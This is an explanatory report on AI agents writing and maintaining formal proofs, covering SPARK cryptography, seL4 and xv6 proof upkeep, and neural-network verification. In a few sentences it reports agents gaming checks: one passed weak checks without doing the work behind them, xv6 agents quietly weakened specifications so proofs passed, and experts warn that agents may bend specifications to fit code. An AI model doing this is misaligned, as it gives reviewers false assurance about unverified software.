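Better tools can reduce how much reviewers have to read. In Pulse, a program could originally meet its specification even if it looped forever, so reviewers had to check by eye that each loop would end. Swamy's colleague Gabriel Ebner added a way to prove that loops end, and the agents soon used it on nearly every loop in the library.

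### Running a specification as a test

In property-based testing, a program generates many random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. The same technique can show that a specification is too weak by finding a wrong answer that it accepts, such as the array of zeros. The 2026 Proofs and Intuitions blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that this approach flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. The post recommends testing as a less laborious alternative to proving that a specification is adequate, although testing can't show that no weakness remains.

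That 10% also affects evaluations of AI-written specifications, which often test whether the model's specification is provably equivalent to a human reference. If the reference is too weak, a correct specification fails the test.

According to ETV Bharat, Google DeepMind researchers tested their specification of the Signal protocol by putting two old, already fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the system proved that the resulting code was insecure. It could not have done so if the specification had been too weak to exclude those bugs. Two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

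When the specification is a model of existing software, researchers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. *Bitcoin's 21 Million Limit Doesn't Enforce Itself*, from In Bitcoin We Trust, describes the engineer Keagan McClelland's project to formalize parts of Bitcoin in Lean. He compared his version with Bitcoin Core, the software that enforces the currency's rules, on 100,000 generated cases and found no disagreement. The cases covered only some of the rules for transactions. An earlier version of his model made an assumption about Bitcoin's behavior that most readers would have found reasonable but that was wrong.

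Anthropic used a similar comparison for FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team wrote a slow program in Lean to check this evidence, with a proof that it accepts only what the theorem covers, and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test. But the team doesn't promise that the paper describing the protocol, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand, and Anthropic supplies a visualizer to help.

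Apple has also tried to make outside review easier. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple verified its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, against the official standards and published the formal models with a tool for recreating them in Isabelle. The proof work exposed a missing step in an early ML-DSA implementation that could, in rare cases, produce wrong output. Apple still combined the proofs with conventional testing and independent review.

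### A security library in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows which defects remain after proof when an agent writes both the code and its specification. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write security software in SPARK from published standards. An agent wrote tests, then contracts (conditions that must hold before and after each procedure), then the code and its loop invariants. GNATprove, SPARK's verifier, returned failed proof obligations (formulas for the solvers to prove) to the agent. After each project, the agent updated a file of instructions for the next one.

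Philipp chose among the agent's proposals and reviewed its work but wrote no code or proofs. He switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce cost, and saw no change in quality. The solvers failed on two problems, one about byte positions in ML-KEM and one about rearranging bits in the cipher AES, so the agent proved those in Isabelle.

| Software | Lines of code | Proof obligations | What the proof covers |
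|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for hashing, AES and one key-exchange function; no run-time errors in the rest |
| VPN key exchange (IKEv2) | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| Secure web connections (TLS 1.3) and chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | No run-time errors; correct reading of its data formats |
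| SSH connection | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |
| Total | 77,700 | 49,280 | |

Run-time errors are faults such as overflow or reading outside an array. The proofs for most of the collection therefore establish only a safety property. The hash map is different because a person wrote both the code and the specification. Without the hash map, the total is 44,241 obligations.

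Philipp reports that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The figure comes from one module, FrodoKEM, another method of key exchange that should resist quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation with a proof of no run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours:

240 working hours ÷ 6 hours = 40

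Including the time for review and for building the instruction file reduces the ratio to about 20. Both sides proved the same property, so this comparison is fairer than most reported AI speed-ups. But it covers only one developer and one module, and Philipp calls it illustrative only. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model charges.

The proof missed a serious defect in FrodoKEM. FrodoKEM packs a message into a table of numbers, and the number of bits per entry depends on the security level. The agent's code always used two, which is right only for the smallest version. The code passed every proof obligation, and the smallest version passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs). The vectors for the larger versions exposed the error. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification.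 But the proof covered only run-time errors, so it might be more accurate to say that the specification never stated how many bits to use.

The SSH defect was harder to see. SSH lets two computers set up an encrypted connection, and each derives its keys by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

Standard: hash(K, H, X, session identifier)

Agent: hash(K, X, H, session identifier)

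Here K is the secret both computers share, H summarizes their exchange so far, and X indicates which key to make. All the proof obligations passed. When Philipp tested the software against OpenSSH, the widely used implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it depends on H but not on the derived keys. The connection then failed at the first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have connected successfully, since both would have made the same mistake. He therefore considers tests against independent software essential when an agent writes both the code and the tests.

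More than once, an agent passed a weak check without doing the work the check was meant to verify, and Philipp relied partly on human review to catch this.

From the start, the proofs excluded some properties, including the absence of timing leaks, which let an attacker learn a secret by measuring how long a program takes. Philipp used measurement tools to look for such leaks. His guarantees also depend on an unverified compiler and on unverified code for random numbers and network connections. He did not separately audit the tests the agent generated.

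### Letting agents choose what to prove

In *Lean Squad* (2026), Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, presents a workflow he built in which AI agents study a codebase, decide what is worth specifying, write the specifications, and prove theorems in Lean. On three real codebases, it produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems with what he calls "near-zero" human labor, and it found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

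The bugs are better evidence of the specifications' strength than the number of theorems, because they show that some of the specifications excluded behavior the software actually had. An agent that chooses its own statements can produce many easy ones, and the restated definition in Wayne's example would also count as a theorem. The labor is near zero only if nobody reads the statements. At five minutes each, reading 1,200 would take 100 hours.

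Another experiment tested how well a model infers what existing code is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the code of four open-source projects with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should follow. The researchers counted a bug as found when the model produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. One method was for the model to write an informal proof that the code was correct, without a proof assistant. It found 8 of the bugs this way when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. An agent doing ordinary code review found 11 bugs without the supplied rule and 20 with it.

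So the model could do the reasoning in every case, but it often lacked the specification. Newer models are better at inferring it. In code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that improvement may come from memory, since the recent models recognized most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognized, the same three models found none, one and five, respectively.

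A programmer reports a similar experience in the blog post *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*. The programmer set out to prove that a fix for the bug behind the 2023 failure of the UK's air traffic control system was correct. The bug was in software that had to relate two versions of the same flight plan. The programmer found language models excellent at routine proofs but "not great at specs", and the proof became manageable only after the programmer restated the problem in algebraic terms.

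### Has the work only moved?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that as proof became automatic, the difficulty would move to the specification. He considered this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also expected AI to help translate specifications between formal and ordinary language, and thought the risk of losing meaning in translation was manageable.

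Swamy's numbers support the first part, since people have to read about 5% of what his agents wrote. The second part is less certain, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof but not a wrong specification, and Swamy's reviewing agents missed an error that a specialist caught.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, are more worried. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who let AI automate their specifications may get a false sense of security. The seL4 team found many errors in the kernel's design because they had to understand why proof attempts failed. If an agent deals with those failures, people lose that chance to notice errors. The agent may report that a statement is false, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the Atmosphere lemmas, but it may also change the specification to fit the code.

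Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Proofcraft sells its expertise and Antithesis sells its tests, so both have a commercial interest in their accounts. But Philipp's SSH defect is the same kind of event, and he was arguing for verification.

Theorem Labs hopes to avoid most of the work of reviewing specifications, which grows with the amount of code if people review every one. The company proposes that they instead review a program that generates specifications for a whole class of tasks, the approach it used for the translations in lf-lean. New tasks in the class then need no further review. CompCert already works this way in one respect, because its single theorem covers every program it compiles.

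In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem applied a similar idea to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed random input to a library and watch for crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries do not crash under stated conditions. One bug this work exposed, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, far more than a tester would normally try.

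Nobody had to write a separate specification for each library, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them and programmers had already chosen which functions to test. The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs in a modeled version of Linux and don't include functional correctness.

The approach works less well for new behavior. Theorem Labs argues that much feature work preserves what a program already does, so the new specification follows easily from the old one. Someone still has to specify what changes, which for a new kernel or protocol is nearly everything. Published standards are a promising middle case, because many programs implement the same one. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications beside the text and the test vectors. If the SSH standard had a formal version, the swapped key fields would have made the proof fail, both in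 his software and in any other program checked against it. An error in the formal specification, like the one in the ML-KEM specification, would also affect all of those programs.

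## Keeping proofs valid as code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program and is checked by one version of a prover against one model of the hardware. If any of these changes, the prover may reject the proof, and someone has to repair it. This work recurs for as long as people maintain the system. The seL4 team has been repairing and extending its proofs since 2009. In the xv6 project, agents made the repairs, and the median repair after a change to the kernel's source took 35 minutes.

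### Why a proof breaks

The seL4 forum thread *L4v CRefine Failures Caused by Kernel Code Modifications* describes a small change that broke a proof. A user wanted to bring the kernel's C code closer to MISRA C, an industry coding standard with a guideline that a function should return only at its end. One function returned early on an error, so the user stored the result in a variable and returned it on the last line. The compiler produced identical machine code from both versions, but the proof failed.

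The old proof could assume that no error had occurred once execution got past the early return. In the new version both cases reach the following lines, so the proof has to track which case it is in. Gerwin Klein replied that proofs usually follow the structure of the code closely, so any structural change to verified code means changing the proof. The user asked whether the repair could be skipped if both versions compiled to identical machine code. Klein answered that this would work only until the next real change to the kernel, when the compiler might treat the two versions differently. The user had also run a checking tool that reported about 4,000 breaches of the standard's "required" rules, so full compliance could mean a lot of proof repair.

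A proof about machine code breaks even more easily. If a programmer adds a line to one function in xv6, that function gets longer, the functions after it move to new addresses, and the instructions that call them change. The proof of a function that nobody edited can then fail because it contains an old address.

Hardware models change when people find mistakes in them or need more detail. The processor model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich adopted allowed one processor to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. They noticed the mistake because they could not finish proving their invariant about page tables, which record these mappings. After they corrected the model, agents had to revise the page-table proofs.

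A new version of the prover can break a proof even if nothing else has changed. In a solver-based verifier such as SPARK, the solver searches for the proof again on every run. A new release uses different heuristics, so it finds many proofs more easily but misses a few that the old one found. In proof assistants, changes to tactics and libraries can also break proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering*, the seL4 team updates its proofs for new releases of Isabelle as well as for new features and processors.

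A team could avoid proof maintenance by never changing the code, the compiler or the prover. That may be reasonable for a small device with a fixed purpose, but a kernel has to support new processors. Verified code has no implementation bugs to fix, which removes one common reason for change.

### What changes cost the seL4 team

Klein (2009) and his co-authors recorded the cost of three changes that they made during the original project:

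| Change | Size of the change | Work to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | Altered 12% of the prototype and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, single-use permissions to answer a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

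Local optimizations that users could not observe were cheaper than any of these, and their cost was roughly proportional to their size.

When a change affected the invariants, its size was a poor guide to how much proof work it required. Adding reply capabilities was a small change, but the kernel now had to create and delete permissions while sending a message. Previously, it had created and deleted them only under carefully controlled conditions. Some facts the proof needed at these new points were false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The larger change left the old invariants mostly alone but added many new ones that every kernel operation had to preserve.

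The team made these changes before it counted its 2009 totals, so the 11 person-years for the kernel proofs probably include the two larger ones. If so, they account for about a quarter of that effort, although some of the work on them was proving new features correct.

The proofs have grown much faster than the kernel since then:

| Year | Lines of proof |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 200,000 |
| 2014 | 480,000 |
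| 2017 | over 600,000 |
| 2021 | 1 million |

The kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C in 2017. Much of the proof's growth came from new theorems and new versions of the kernel. Andronick (2019) says in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that seL4 has no single proof, but a number of proofs about variants for different hardware and with different features. A change to shared code can therefore affect several proofs.

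Line counts do not measure how much labor the upkeep takes. In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that the field still needed to understand how hard it is to adapt proofs to new requirements, and they limited their own studies to first-time development. One later figure comes from the confidentiality work, where changing the specification and the old proofs took 18.5 person-months.

*Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) describes how the team limits the damage from each change, but gives no figure for the effort of moving to a new processor. By then the proofs covered three processor architectures. The team had split part of the proof into a general portion and a portion for each architecture, and was extending the split. On RISC-V, the proof treats the levels of the page table as instances of one regular structure, which let the team finish much faster. The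 team also writes proofs that refer to a named collection of facts, such as the sizes of all hardware tables, instead of one particular size, so a proof may still work if a size changes.

These methods depend on guessing correctly what will change. If a new feature cuts across the boundaries the team has chosen, repairing the proofs can take a lot of work. Klein and Kolanski name support for several processors as one such feature. Many code changes come from people outside the verification team, so an automatic service checks the proofs whenever code or proofs change and records which version of the proofs fits which version of the kernel.

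### Repairs by agents in the xv6 project

Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times in 102 days. They found the logged session for 25 of these updates and measured the agent's working time from the update request to the finished commit. They also updated the RISC-V model three times.

| Change | Agent time | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| xv6 source, cheapest update | 2 minutes | — |
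| xv6 source, median update | 35 minutes | 2 |
| xv6 source, most expensive update | 12.2 hours | — |
| xv6 source, all 25 updates | 39.5 hours | 157 |
| RISC-V model, correction of the page-table bug | 10.9 hours | — |
| RISC-V model, different handling of axioms | 1.7 hours | — |
| RISC-V model, separate labels for reading instructions and data | 0.8 hours | — |

The 26 updates to the source took 1.8% of the agents' total time on the project. In total, tools regenerated about 1.5 million lines, such as the listing of the kernel's instructions, and agents changed another 118,420 lines of specification and proof, with a median of 2,822 per update. Kaashoek and Zeldovich think human proof engineers probably wouldn't want to fix so much text after every recompile.

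The updates took little time partly because the researchers asked the agents to automate them. The agents replaced many fixed addresses in the proofs with names that a tool looks up, and wrote scripts that correct the remaining offsets. The longest update took almost a third of the total time. A programmer had added a check to the C code that changed what the function did, so its specification had to change at the same time as most of the kernel's addresses moved. The 10.9-hour change to the processor model also involved more than the bug fix, since the corrected version included several unrelated updates.

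The measurements record human effort only as prompts, so the number of minutes the researchers spent on each repair is unknown. The measured time runs from request to commit, so it excludes any separate sessions in which agents built the scripts. The proof was also still growing, so an early update had less to repair than the same update would have today.

Most of these repairs also belong with local changes at the low-effort end of the seL4 team's scale. Changes to existing specifications took longest, because a stronger specification for one system call can affect many other files. For the `echo` example, Kaashoek and Zeldovich strengthened specifications over many rounds, each taking about an hour. They also replaced their first model of shared memory, in which every processor sees each write immediately, with a more realistic one in which a processor may briefly read an old value. That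 change kept an agent stuck for two days on the file system's proofs. Testing the disk model against an emulator showed that disks may finish requests out of order, so the disk driver's invariant and proofs had to change too. The logs contain no total for any of these changes, so there is no agent figure to compare with the person-year for reply capabilities.

Agents were also better at writing new proofs than at revising old ones. Even a simple reorganization needed careful prompts and supervision, because the agents tended to return to the design already in the files. This could become a larger problem as a project ages, since maintenance is mostly revision.

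### Reviving an old SPARK proof

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes the repair of a proof that broke when the prover changed. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. Seven years earlier, he had proved some routines that copy data between areas of memory. The code had not changed, but the newest prover could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that fixing it by hand would take several days, and he kept putting it off. An agent given a few high-level hints fixed it in about an hour.

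He then asked the agent to make the proof easier for the solver. The agent reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120 and lowered the effort setting from level 4 to level 2. Later checks should take less computation, and the proof may be less likely to fail on the next release. Most of the elapsed time was spent running the prover rather than the language model.

The task suited an agent well. The code already contained the specification and many assertions showing why it was correct. The agent also had Ochem's original article about the proof, and the prover identified each check that failed. Ochem knew the code was right, so the agent did not have to work out whether a failure meant a bug. This is a single case from a company with an interest in the result, and "several days" is an estimate.

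The US defense research agency DARPA has a program aimed at the same problem, called PROVERS. According to the announcement HSToday published in 2023, the program is to develop tools that help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to verify and that reduce the work of proof repair. A red team will attack the resulting systems, and a separate research center will evaluate the tools quantitatively. DARPA says an earlier project, PEARLS, demonstrated the idea of using machine learning to write and maintain proofs. The announcement includes no results. DARPA planned PROVERS to last 42 months and met potential bidders in April 2023, so on that schedule it could not finish before late 2026.

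### What an agent-written proof costs to keep

Checking time is the easiest of the new running costs to measure. A full check of xv6 takes 81 minutes: 56 for the proofs themselves, 17 for listing the axioms behind the main theorem, 6 for testing the hardware model, and 2 for preparing the processor model and the kernel's code.

The project averaged about 76 commits a day. Fully checking each one would have taken about 102 hours of machine time per day, enough to keep more than four such machines running around the clock. The faster Lean version would need about 20 hours, so one machine could keep up. Agents can also check only the affected files. Each function's proof relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, not on their proofs, so a change inside one function often doesn't affect the other proofs. This helps less when a recompile moves most of the addresses.

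Proofs that check faster can also break more easily. Klein and Kolanski recommend automation because a tactic that searches for a proof is more likely to still work after a change. The step-by-step xv6 proofs check faster but are more likely to need repair, so that style makes sense only while agents can repair proofs cheaply.

Text that nobody has read may also add to the cost. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of the xv6 proof, and the project also has about 165,000 lines of design notes. Rocq would reject an invalid proof, but an agent making a repair might quietly weaken a specification so that the proof passes. This happened early in the project, when each function's specification and proof were in the same file. The researchers moved specifications into separate files so that agents could see which ones to leave alone. If the main theorem depends on a weakened specification, the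 final proof fails. A person still has to check that the main theorem has not changed.

The xv6 logs show that agents can repair proofs that no person has read. They do not show how long a person would need to take over such a project, for example if a change required a new design that the agents could not find. The seL4 team, by contrast, had written its proofs by hand and already knew why each invariant was there.

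A project may also come to depend on a particular model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Anthropic's Fable model to direct large changes, and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet for individual proofs and most of the work on checking speed. They made all the measured repairs with Anthropic's tools, so their figures don't measure how well another company's model would do. They paid a flat subscription price, so the cost of each repair has to be estimated. Allocating the subscription bill by agent time gives about $50 for all 25 source updates, but a team paying by the token could pay far more.

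Losing access to a model would not invalidate any finished proof, because the checker runs without the model. The project also depends less on its proof assistant than one might expect. When one of the two researchers switched their shared files from Rocq to Lean, the other noticed little except the speed. Losing the model would mainly affect future repairs. Open models such as Kimi K2.6, which a team could run on its own machines, still struggle with long proofs. A team that had only such a model might have to hire people for the harder repairs, and they would start from a proof that no person had written.

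## Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network runs on very little code. An image classifier multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds a list of numbers, replaces negative results with zero, and repeats this for each layer. Its behavior comes almost entirely from the numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts automatically. The classifier VGG-16 has 138 million of them. The seL4 team could find invariants because the kernel's designers had a reason for each data structure, whereas no one chose VGG-16's parameters for reasons that a proof could use.

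Neural networks are also hard to specify. A programmer can define a sorted list, but nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, meaning that the network gives a particular image the same label even if every pixel changes by a small amount. A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the label is right, and it covers only images very close to the chosen one.

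### Bounding the outputs and splitting cases

Programs called verifiers prove such properties automatically. A verifier starts with the set of allowed inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If every output in the range satisfies the property, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier divides the problem into cases and calculates a tighter range for each.

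Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, and two neurons, *a* and *b*:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 2x − 1)
output = a − b
```

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method gives each neuron its own interval. Here *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it combines *a* = 1, which happens only when *x* = 1, with *b* = 0, which happens only when *x* is at most 0.5.

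A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in *x*. For inputs between −1 and 1, *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at least (2*x* − 1)/4. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels *x* and shows that *a* − *b* is at most 0.75, which is still too high for the proof. Multiplying 2*x* − 1 by any number between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound for *b*, and one quarter gives the lowest bound on *a* − *b*.

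The verifier now splits on the sign of *x*. If *x* is negative, both neurons are zero, so the output is zero. Otherwise *a* equals *x* and *b* is at least *x* − 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The property holds in both cases, so the verifier needs no further splits.

Many verifiers use zonotopes, which record what several quantities have in common. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs, where each *e* is an unknown between −1 and 1:

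```
x1 = 1 − e1/2 − e3/2
x2 = 1 + e1/2 + e2/2
```

Each input lies between 0 and 2, so separate intervals would allow their sum to range from 0 to 4. In the zonotope, the unknown *e1* cancels and the sum lies between 1 and 3. Approximating a neuron usually adds another unknown. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), verifiers limit the number of unknowns for speed, sometimes by eliminating a few.

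### The worst case

A neuron needs no approximation if its input is positive for every allowed network input, or negative for every one. Only the remaining neurons can force the proof to split into cases, but *n* of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such properties is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

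The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose three inputs are each 0 or 1, and the puzzle requires at least one of them to be 1. One neuron can check this:

1 − max(0, 1 − *x1* − *x2* − *x3*)

The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Other neurons can check the remaining conditions and rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input makes the network output success would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. This limit applies no matter who writes the verifier or how.

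Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Verifiers for large networks usually use sound but incomplete methods, which may return "unknown" but should never report a false property as proved.

### What the 2026 competition proved

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs competing verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

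The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds with adjustable slopes, as in the example above, and computes them on a graphics processor. On the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | about 20 minutes on average |
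| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |

Fifteen of the VGG-16 proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The properties covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, each property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit.

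VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022 and is still its largest network. Large open-weight language models such as Kimi K2 have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many, and the developers of the leading closed models don't publish their parameter counts. The competition's vision transformers are closer in design to language models, which are also transformers, but a trillion-parameter model is about 13 million times their size.

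The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property but left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided, although the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products badly. The benchmark's transformers had already been simplified to make verification easier, with only two or three layers and a substitute for one of the standard operations.

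Work on language models has begun. The developers of NeuralSAT, another verifier, have proposed ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT-style models, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses applying zonotope methods to language models.

### Computing time and missing specifications

Nobody wrote a proof by hand for any of these results, and scripts generated many of the specifications from randomly chosen images. The main recurring cost is computing time. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, supplied six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. When he ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems about them, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, a total of more than 800 machine-hours.

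Training a network this way also lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Kaulen's network for very small pixel changes labeled 84% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the label robust for 66%. The network for changes four times as large labeled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove the label robust for 35%.

Better algorithms have been reducing the computing time for years. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* describes a 2024 competition among tools that verify systems steered by neural networks, in which some returning tools were up to ten times faster than the year before.

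Missing specifications are harder to deal with. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, comes closest to specifying a property people might want from a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box.

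α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces, so it does not always reveal a practical failure. A proof has gaps as well. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) addresses robustness over all inputs instead of around one chosen example. But global robustness requires only that the network respond consistently. It does not define a correct answer, let alone a property like "does not deceive the user".

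### Compact proofs

A verifier treats a network's parameters as numbers without meaning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works makes a proof about it shorter. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained to output the largest of several numbers.

The most direct proof runs the model on every possible input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. A shorter proof is possible if someone has worked out that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most attention. This proof checks that the larger number in each pair gets enough extra attention, which takes about 2,000 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. It has to make a worst-case allowance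 for anything the explanation leaves out, so its bound may be weaker.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better leads to shorter proofs about it, and that the tightness of the bound measures how faithful an explanation is. But they could not shorten the copying part of the proof by much, and they learned nothing new about the model from the proofs.

The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless errors, the parts of the network that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose ten of these parts can each shift the output by 0.1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the shifts typically add up to about 0.3, but a worst-case proof has to allow for all ten pushing the same way, which gives 1.0. In a deeper network, these allowances can build up until the bound is useless. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case proofs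 with estimates of typical behavior, which would be a weaker guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. It presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations by turning each into a program that computes a bound on the model's performance. This is useful to interpretability researchers, but it falls far short of a guarantee about a large language model.

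### Where agents could help

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the verifier Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 main-track problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no wrong answers. Bak had written an earlier verifier, nnenum, and helps to organize the competition, so he brought years of experience to those two months of work. The evidence that Vibecheck is correct comes from ordinary testing and the competition, and nobody has published a proof.

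That matters because verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, including the winner, which did so once. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, lost points on 94 problems. Agate lost points on 955, partly because of a late bug that garbled its counterexamples.

The organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT lost points on ten problems in other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose faulty verifiers. The results don't show whether ACT's perfect score comes from a breakthrough or a bug.

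Most neural network verifiers return a verdict without a proof that a separate checker could examine, so users must trust the whole tool, including how it rounds numbers. Rounding had already caused trouble in the competition's scoring because earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin. A proof and a counterexample for the same problem could therefore both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly.

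Proof agents could address this in two ways. They could prove that a verifier's method is sound, which would cover every network it analyzes. Or the verifier could record its bounds and splits for a small verified checker to examine, though these records could be very large because they would have to cover every split. Both approaches are ordinary software verification, which agents do well. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs.

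Agents might also reduce the computing time by splitting a network into parts. The verifier could then prove that the first part's output always meets some condition, and that the second part behaves correctly whenever the condition holds. NeuralSAT's developers have published such a method. A wrong guess at the condition would waste computing time but could not produce a false proof, so an agent could safely try many. But finding the condition resembles finding an invariant, the part of the xv6 proof that agents did worst. It may be even harder in a network, because the values passing between layers have no documented meaning. The 2026 competition did not test whether agents can do it.

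At present, the most practical use of these proofs may be to verify a small network inside a larger system whose specification people can write. One competition problem concerns a network that controls a simulated quadrotor drone. The specification uses a function *V* that acts like energy. If *V* falls at every step from every state in a region, the drone settles down instead of losing control. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples for the other 12. These proofs cover whole regions of possible states rather than only the surroundings of one image. But the model of the drone's physics is a small neural network that approximates the real equations, so the value of the proofs depends on how accurate that approximation is.

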